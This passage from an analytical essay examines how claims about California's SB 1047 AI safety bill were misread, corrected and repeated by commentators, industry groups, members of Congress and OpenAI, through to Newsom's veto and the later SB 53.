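Quintin Pope, one of the critics who had raised the retraining problem, argued that a model could pass the bill's $500 million damage threshold without making any crime worse. The FBI had put the damage from internet crime in 2023 at about $12.5 billion. If 5 percent of criminals used the best open model, he calculated, it would be involved in $625 million of damage a year. Mowshowitz answered that the bill counted only damage caused in particular ways, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. He was right about the listed harms, but the bill also had a catch-all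 for harms of "comparable severity", which he agreed needed clearer wording.

Mowshowitz also saw a deeper problem with the spring text, which compared a criminal who had a covered model with one who had none. Once covered models become ordinary office tools, almost everything is harder without one, including routine work such as a criminal gang's payroll. In his Asterisk article, he proposed comparing the criminal with someone who had access to covered models already established as safe.

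By June 5 Wiener had made a change to that effect. Under the new wording, which the Assembly committee's analysis reprints, the test was whether the harm would be harder to cause "without access to a covered model that does not qualify for a limited ...". Exempt models therefore became part of the baseline. It is unclear whether Wiener got the idea from Mowshowitz. The change lasted only two weeks before the committee's staff replaced the whole comparison, which they thought too generous. They gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's maker "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

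### Mistakes that came from shortening

Mowshowitz's August guide is roughly 15,000 words long. He knew that few people would finish it, so he put two summaries at the top. He warned that the first was "a bit lossy", and both summaries together contain some of the guide's mistakes.

In the shorter summary, Mowshowitz writes that critical harm "means $500 million in damages from related incidents, or mass casualties". This leaves out how the damage had to be caused. In the spring he had listed almost exactly this reading among the biggest misconceptions about the bill. He also writes that the Attorney General could fine a developer whose violation led to a critical harm, and otherwise could only ask for a court order. Much smaller harms, or an imminent threat, would have been enough for a penalty. He describes the condition for penalties correctly further down, in a list of amendments he had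 adapted from someone else's summary.

His Asterisk article has a similar problem in its discussion of perjury. In his long spring post, he reported nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. These were apparently federal cases, since he referred to the Northern District. In the article, he described them as "only a handful of prosecutions in all of 2022". Perjury under SB 1047 would have been a state crime, so neither figure is much evidence of how often state prosecutors bring such cases.

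Alexander repeated a more important mistake by Mowshowitz, who wrote in Asterisk that a developer could get the exemption by giving "reasonable assurance" that its model was not hazardous. At the time, that was the standard for the safety protocol, and the exemption's was stricter. Alexander used the weaker standard to answer people who thought the bill demanded proof of safety, and explained it as a legal term for having "jumped through the right number of hoops". Mowshowitz's long post had quoted a considerably more demanding definition from Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which called it a high but not absolute level of assurance. Wiener changed the exemption's standard to reasonable assurance by June 5, so the claim about the exemption became correct a few weeks after it appeared.

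Alexander was also more confident in his main text than in his notes. He wrote that the bill "specifically says" the shutdown duty applied only to copies still in the company's possession. In a footnote, he quoted the clause, conceded that it was "a little ambiguous", and reported that Asterisk had checked the intended meaning with Wiener's office. The footnote is the better account because it shows that this reading came from the senator's staff, not from the bill's wording.

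The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* quotes no clauses that a reader could check it against. It changes "shall consider" outside guidance to "should consider", which makes a duty sound like advice. Its entries on cyberattacks and autonomous models omit mass casualties, and it mentions cyberattacks only where a model gives instructions, not where the model carries out the attack. It also assigns to "the developer" a record-keeping duty that the bill gave to operators of computing clusters. It is clearer than the bill on the most disputed point, stating explicitly that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies of open-weight models held by other people.

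### Text and prediction

Quoting the bill helped but did not always prevent misreadings. In the comments on Mowshowitz's February post, the reader who had pointed to California's public libraries accepted a narrower meaning of "hazardous" after the exchange. The Chamber of Progress quoted the exemption's wording but still concluded that the bill "requires certifying safety" before any testing. It ignored the neighboring clause, which let a developer forgo the exemption.

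Ball and Mowshowitz disagreed partly about how to read a law. Ball assumed that the state might enforce the bill to the letter. Mowshowitz expected prosecutors and courts to use common sense, and thought that if existing laws were read the way the critics read this bill, everyone would be in jail within a week. Ball replied that people who had tried to build a nuclear power plant in the United States would know that officials often do enforce laws to the letter.

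Ball's approach is safer for a new statute with no case law, but he did not apply it consistently. In the rebuttal he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in prison. He then asked how an uncertain claim about the future could be "knowingly false", as perjury usually requires. He kept his claim about prison even though this question undermined it, since the legal meaning of "perjury" is part of what the text says. He conceded another point, writing "Mea culpa" and explaining that by "new open source AI models" he had meant new foundation models, not modified versions of existing ones.

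His April summary wrongly refers to models that autonomously cause "tens of millions in damage"; the bill's figure was $500 million. In Andreessen Horowitz's interview, the interviewer described the compute threshold as operations per second, although it was a total, and said that Apple's Macintosh G4 would have exceeded the bill's limits. Midha explained the unit correctly but then called the G4 "a great historical example". At about a billion operations per second, a G4 would have needed some three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

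Greenblatt was the most careful to separate his forecasts from the bill's text. He listed the beliefs about enforcement that his support depended on, and said he would oppose the bill if courts rejected exemptions for models that testers could reasonably clear, such as GPT-4. He also told readers that he had spent only about four hours reading and writing. Alexander offered bets on whether, if the bill passed, a big AI company would leave California, Meta would soon stop publishing weights, or compliance would take a large share of budgets. None of these bets was settled, because the bill was vetoed.

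Identifying which version of the bill an explanation covered mattered as much as any of this. Context Fund named the July 3 revision in the title of its analysis. In his August post on Hyperdimensional, Ball linked to his February post and warned that many provisions had changed since, but anyone who reached the February post another way would not have seen the warning.

### Who read them

There are no published figures for how many legislators or voters read these accounts, but some recommendations are on record. Ball said his February post got most of its attention from a link on Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, which later ran his April summary. The Chamber of Progress cited a newspaper article he wrote. Mowshowitz's February post also came out as a podcast read by text-to-speech software. After the Assembly vote, Aaronson's *In Support of SB 1047* referred readers to TechCrunch,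 Vox and Mowshowitz for details.

These endorsements were not independent readings. Alexander said he was skeptical at first and that Mowshowitz changed his mind. This is evidence that a long explainer could persuade someone, but it also meant that Mowshowitz's slip about the exemption reached a second audience. Alexander did not mention in his spring newsletter that someone he knew had explained AI risk to the senator before the bill existed. He disclosed this after the veto, in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*.

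Few of the best-known explainers were lawyers, and Ball said that he was not one. One supporter who explained the final text on LessWrong checked its tort terms with a law professor. The supporter told readers that one of the bill's sponsors had recommended the professor, and that a fully independent lawyer would have cost too much. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the legal scholar Weil (2024) reached a conclusion that neither camp was promoting. Weil praised the bill as a first step but thought it did too little to protect the public, and wanted developers to be strictly liable for the harm their models caused.

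## Which misreadings spread, and which corrections had an effect?

SB 1047 drew little attention for almost three months after Wiener introduced it. Then, as Mowshowitz described in Asterisk, strong objections spread across Twitter and Substack within about a week. Some pointed to real problems in the bill, while others misunderstood how laws work.

### The first week on X

An unsigned list of posts on X gives a partial record of objections to the bill from April 28 to May 5, 2024. Its compiler searched for "sb 1047" and sorted objections by 35 people under 11 headings. The largest group, 11 of the 38 links, concerned harm to open source and small developers, or big companies using regulation against their rivals. Nine posts warned of damage to California's economy or of companies leaving. No heading mentions the two claims that later became best known, about prison and a kill switch, though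 some of the posts may have raised them.

The compiler collected only criticism, so the list does not show how common each objection was. It shows that Midha and Casado of Andreessen Horowitz were already objecting, as were Pope and Askonas, who had found the retraining flaw. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page by a group opposed to the bill, links to a collection of 37 comments from X, which may be the same list. The page also quotes the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley asking legislators not to "criminalize the researcher who created the model". From the New World, a website that campaigned against the bill, included Context Fund's page in its reading list.

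The performance clause and the retraining flaw were real defects, and criticism of them helped change the bill within about six weeks. In his open letter of May 20, Wiener wrote that he had met many people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community "since the uptick of attention online" and was considering new definitions of a covered model and a derivative. Both were in the text by June 5. He also announced the $100 million cost test in advance, telling critics "We're not looking to cover startups", as Transformer reported.

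### Letters in June, July and August

Y Combinator's June letter gave the prison claim a much larger audience. About 140 start-ups signed the letter. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill*, which counted more than 130 founders as signatories, traced the claim to the perjury clause.

The letter also argued that a "frontier model" designation could plausibly apply to Google's search algorithm. On July 1 Wiener replied that SB 1047 did not use the term "frontier model". It did, in creating a Frontier Model Division, which he mentioned in the same reply. But his main point was sound, because the bill regulated "covered models", and a search algorithm would have had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds to qualify.

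Wiener also made the prison claim sound stronger than it was. Y Combinator had written that developers "could go to jail", but in his introduction he restated this as a claim that the bill "will send model developers to prison". He asked both investment firms for detailed amendments and said neither had sent any. Later that month he spoke at Y Combinator and told the audience he was open to dropping the Frontier Model Division, according to LAist, and he dropped it in August.

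Two weeks after Wiener's letter, the Fortune article *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) accurately quoted his statement that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. It did not add that the bill's text allowed earlier lawsuits, so it spread a supporter's mistake to a national magazine's readers.

Andreessen Horowitz conceded some points in its August 2 reply. Midha had said in June that the bill required developers to show their models could not possibly be misused. The firm's chief legal officer instead quoted the bill's statement that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and complained that the standard was vague. He also accepted most of Wiener's account of perjury. However, he insisted that the shutdown duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it, citing wording the committee had introduced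 in June. He accepted that the duty covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them.

The firm also quoted its own warning differently from how Wiener had quoted it. Wiener's version warned of criminal liability for "model developers", which matches the June interview. The firm's August version warned of liability for "startups and their founders", few of whom the bill would have covered. The firm may have been quoting a different statement.

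Wiener cited a planned advisory council as evidence that the bill supported open source. Andreessen Horowitz replied that courts might use the council's guidelines to decide what was reasonable, so an open-source developer could be sued for ignoring them. Pirate Wires (2024) repeated the firm's main charges on August 13 without checking them against the bill.

### From an op-ed to Congress

Fei-Fei Li's op-ed appeared in Fortune on August 6. Three days later CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, summarized it for the Chamber's members alongside a description of the bill that was seven weeks out of date. The description placed the Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology and included a requirement that computing clusters shut down "in the event of an emergency", but the committee had changed both provisions in June.

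In August, the journalist Lovely argued in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz's misleading claims had passed through "more reputable people" until others cited them as fact. He said the claims went from the firm to Li, then to members of Congress, then to Nancy Pelosi, and finally to OpenAI.

The later steps in this chain are well documented. The eight House members who wrote to Newsom on August 15 cited Li's op-ed, and so did Pelosi in her statement against the bill, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. But there is no public evidence that Andreessen Horowitz gave Li her argument. She could have drawn it from the bill's ambiguous phrase about "a covered model".

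The link from the firm to Zoe Lofgren is also unproven. Her letter of August 7, published by House Science Committee Democrats, mentions neither the firm nor Li in its footnotes. Lofgren and Andreessen Horowitz cited the same article in The Verge, about Meta withholding a model from Europe, to support the same warning about California. The overlap is notable because their letters were written five days apart, but the article covered recent news that anyone following AI regulation might have seen.

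The August 6 letter from NVCA, the venture-capital association, shares 27 consecutive words with the coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics published in June. The shared passage is a prediction that the bill would "stifle innovation, harm California's economy", and weaken American leadership in AI. NVCA may have copied the June letter, or both letters may have come from a common draft.

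The House members reused much of Lofgren's first letter. On August 7 she had written that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks". Wiener objected on August 11 that such risks were not the bill's focus. On August 15 the members complained of "extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). In a letter of August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote only of "speculative misuse". The changes in wording suggest that Lofgren's side had read Wiener's objection, though nobody has said so.

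Supporters had given Lofgren some reason to think the bill was about existential risk. In June, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had called the bill a strong framework in the face of AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". After the veto, Astral Codex Ten still described it as an attempt to reduce the risk of existential catastrophes.

### How industry used the congressional letters

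Trade groups began citing members of Congress within two weeks. On August 28, eight organizations asked Newsom to veto the bill (Chamber of Progress, *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill*, 2024). Their letter, which NetChoice published, quotes the House members on how hard it is to "certify certain outcomes", although the bill no longer required sworn certificates. It also cites Context Fund as evidence that many technologists opposed the bill, but the footnote doesn't mention that Context Fund signed the letter.

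On August 30, two more associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), cited the members' concerns. The link in their footnote ends with a tag naming the technology newsletter Platformer, so the drafters probably found the congressional letter through it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's first letter and a statement by Ro Khanna. NVCA sent its own veto request on September 12.

Lofgren had told Wiener that federal guidance did not yet exist, but in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) in September, a coalition referred to safety standards that NIST's AI Safety Institute had "just released". The coalition said it might support an executive order or a bill the next year based on those standards. If the coalition meant the July document on misuse, that was still a draft.

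### OpenAI's letter and Wiener's reply

In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) avoided most of the disputed readings, including the claims that the bill would imprison developers, force open-weight models off the market or regulate small companies. It mainly argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a matter of national security. It also feared that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that differing state laws would weaken the United States against China.

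OpenAI also predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It supported this by quoting Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere, and noted that Pelosi and other members of Congress opposed the bill. OpenAI accepted that states could legislate on narrower matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

In its letter, OpenAI mistakenly wrote that it had "signed on" to President Biden's executive order, which it said included voluntary commitments. Companies made those commitments in July 2023, before Biden issued the order, as OpenAI correctly explained earlier in the letter.

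Wiener replied the same day, saying that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. His claim was nearly right, because although OpenAI named the safety protocols, the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models, it objected to the state having these responsibilities, not to how the provisions would work.

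### Interests on both sides

Andreessen Horowitz had a large financial interest in the outcome. The firm said in its August letter that it held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. It had also invested in Li's new AI company, and Lovely and Astral Codex Ten say Fortune's readers were not told this. Li should have disclosed the investment, because readers knew her mainly as a Stanford professor. It does not show that she wrote on the firm's behalf or that her reading was wrong.

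Supporters had interests too. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's xAI. Critics pointed out that he held shares in an AI company, and he gave up equity worth about $20 million, according to Astral Codex Ten. Goldman reported that his center received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to the effective altruism movement.

Fortune noted that Wiener, whose bill Pelosi opposed, had been considering a run for her House seat, which might have put him against her daughter Christine. After the bill passed, Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

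Newsom heard from several influential people. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz had hired one of his closest advisers as a lobbyist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall vote, apparently lobbied against SB 1047. That account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, who knew more about their own campaign than about Newsom's private conversations.

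### Which kinds of correction worked?

Public rebuttals had some effect on people writing careful legal arguments. After Wiener's July letter, Andreessen Horowitz replaced its simplest claims about proof and prison with narrower ones. But in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener answered Lofgren's claim about missing guidance and left out the main correction, that developers only had to consider such guidance. The House members repeated the claim four days later. Gandhi made the correction the following week.

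User-written notes on X seem to have had very little effect. The platform lets users propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. The Birdwatch Archive (2024) includes a note from July 19 that cites Goldman's article. In it, a user criticizes a piece for covering safety advocates' conflicts of interest but ignoring those of the bill's critics. The note does not correct any claim about the bill, and its listed ratings date from September 29 and 30, a month after the legislature had voted. The archive does not show whether X displayed the note.

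Committee staff set out in June to correct misconceptions but had little success. Andreessen Horowitz, Lofgren and OpenAI did not cite the staff's analysis in their later letters. The staff had far more influence through the amendments they wrote.

The two sides also worked together on one correction. After opponents published a poll with wording that supporters considered biased, people from both camps agreed on a fairer question and found Californians in favor by 62 to 25 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten. Gandhi's figure, from a poll more favorable to supporters, was 77 percent support among likely voters.

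The table follows the main claims. "Changed" refers to the clause that gave rise to the claim.

| Claim, and the text it described | True of that text? | Correction | Clause changed? | Did the claim persist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers must prove misuse impossible (Midha; June 5 text) | No | The definition in the bill; later Brookings | Yes, to "reasonable care" in August | In weaker form, in the letter NetChoice published |
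| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator; June texts) | No | Wiener, July 1 | Yes, August | Absent from the August 19, 21 and 28 letters |
| The shutdown duty covers models outside the developer's control (Andreessen Horowitz and Li; July 3 text) | Probably not | Wiener, July 1 and August 11 | Yes, August | Absent from the same three letters |
| The bill covers start-ups (Andreessen Horowitz; July 3 text) | Only very well-funded ones | Wiener, July 1 | Yes, June and August | Yes, often as a claim about indirect harm |
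| Firms must adhere to guidance that does not exist (Lofgren; July 3 text) | No | Wiener in part, then Gandhi | Yes, before the claim, in June | Repeated August 15, absent August 19 |
| The first developer answers for other people's changes (Lofgren; July 3 text) | Partly | Gandhi | Yes, August | Yes, after the veto |
| Companies can escape by leaving California (Y Combinator; June texts) | Unsettled | Wiener, July 1 | No | Yes |
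| Supporters: the shutdown duty never covered derivatives outside the developer's control (Wiener; all versions to July 1) | Doubtful for the spring texts | None known | Yes, before the claim, in June | Yes, in Lovely |
| Supporters: the state could sue only after a catastrophe (Wiener; June 20 text) | No | Brookings, in passing | Partly, August | Goldman quoted it |
| Supporters: the bill only ever asked for reasonable assurance (Lovely; all versions before August) | No, the spring exemption was stricter | None known | Yes, before the claim, in June | Not known |
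| Supporters: the bill covers any developer doing business in California (Wiener; June 20 text) | The text did not say so | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | No | Yes, in Wiener's August letter and Gandhi |

### Did amending a clause end the misreading?

According to Brookings, misreadings shaped the final amendments, and false claims about proof probably helped to remove the reasonable assurance standard. This is plausible, but the effect of the misreadings is hard to separate from that of accurate criticism. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill's enforcement, and the shutdown clause was ambiguous.

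Removing a clause from the bill worked best against claims that depended entirely on that clause. Once the perjury penalty was gone, nobody could plausibly say that the bill made an honest mistake perjury. On August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo no longer mentioned the kill switch, and they praised the new public reporting requirements. They still opposed the bill, saying it would push developers toward closed models and that federal controls on physical materials were a better defense against weapons.

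An amendment that only clarified a clause could backfire, as the June definition of a full shutdown did. Wiener vouched for that definition in July but had to amend it again in August, which made his earlier assurance look less reliable.

Claims about how companies would react were much harder to end. In October, Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could do the proper safety tests and still be liable when someone else modified its model. The enrolled bill allowed a defense of reasonable care, but no amendment could have guaranteed that a court would accept that defense.

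The August 28 coalition accepted that supporters had made the amendments in good faith, but did not treat them as an admission that the earlier claims had been right. It said the amendments left the "fundamental problem" in place, which was that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI start-up, had said much the same about earlier changes, telling Goldman in July that he had read every version and that "the essence of the bill remains the same".

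Some critics had called SB 1047 a plot by the largest AI companies to hold back competitors. Astral Codex Ten said the opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google had proved them wrong, and complained that none of these critics had admitted it. The companies' opposition is strong evidence against a plot, but a law can favor large companies that did not want it. Lofgren and Eshoo made this more limited argument when they warned that a few regulated firms might gain influence over the regulator.

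### What the veto message said

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) said the bill would require safeguards against catastrophic harm and create a board to "oversee the development" of large models. This overstated the board's role, which was mainly to approve rules and thresholds. He then noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and said he took the responsibility of regulating them seriously.

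Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also thought the bill might hold back useful innovation, and he wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy".

Newsom's second objection concerned how people use AI. The bill's requirements did not depend on whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

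Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted". He disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve or that the state had no role in matters of national security. He wrote that a California-only law might be justified, but that it had to be based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to work by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, risk studies by his agencies and more than a dozen AI bills he had recently signed. He promised to work with the legislature and outside experts on another approach.

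Newsom did not mention the kill switch, prison, open-weight models, start-ups or the risk of companies leaving California. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, that only the federal government should handle such dangers.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held Newsom's stated view about small models, but Context Fund had already complained that the bill left out "threats from less advanced models". Context Fund did not ask for a stricter law, so its complaint supports Newsom's objection better than his claim to want stronger protection.

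The message and Lofgren's letter of August 7 both contain the phrase "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The eight-word match suggests that someone in Newsom's office had her letter at hand, or that both drew on a common text. A photograph in Roll Call shows Lofgren and Newsom sitting together at the Democratic convention in August, but there is no record of what they discussed there.

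Newsom expressed some caution before Y Combinator's letter, Li's op-ed and the congressional campaign, though after the first wave of criticism on X. At an AI symposium in May, he warned against overregulating and chasing "a shiny object", but also said California had an obligation to lead, according to LAist.

The misreadings may still have contributed indirectly to the veto. Li's claim about open source helped to justify Pelosi's opposition, and Newsom, as a Democratic governor, had reasons to listen to her even if he never used the claim himself. His veto message gives the reasons he was willing to state publicly, but it can't establish how much weight he gave to lobbying, party politics or his own judgment.

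### After the veto

Some of the arguments returned with SB 53. In a press release, the California State Senate said the bill would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law, as Wiener had said of SB 1047. The description fits SB 53 better because the later law relies more on promises that companies write themselves. In a later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection again considered the worry that early safeguards could stifle innovation. It presented this worry alongside a warning from the International AI Safety Report that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

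Opponents also continued to argue for federal control. Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying the issue belonged "at the federal level", according to House Science Committee Democrats, and a lawyer at DLA Piper told Roll Call that he expected more calls for national legislation to avoid conflicting state laws. To establish whether opponents revived the specific misreadings of 2024 against SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, or in the 2025 and 2026 fights over federal pre-emption, researchers would need to make a similar comparison of their statements with those texts.

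Few participants have publicly withdrawn a claim about SB 1047. Ball's February 2024 "Mea culpa" concerned one sentence. Casado retracted a claim from an Andreessen Horowitz letter to President Biden that researchers had solved the "black box" problem of AI models. That letter was about federal policy, though, and Lovely noted that Casado still kept it at the top of his Twitter page. In December 2024 Casado said he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate on regulation (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*), but he was not admitting an error about the bill.

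Others have changed their policy positions. After the veto, Ball suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits, transparency and whistleblowers. Two of those subjects became central to SB 53. According to The Next Web, OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once fought. Newsom revived the idea of a kill switch in a September 2026 order. This does not contradict his veto message, because he had never given the shutdown requirement as a reason for rejecting the bill.
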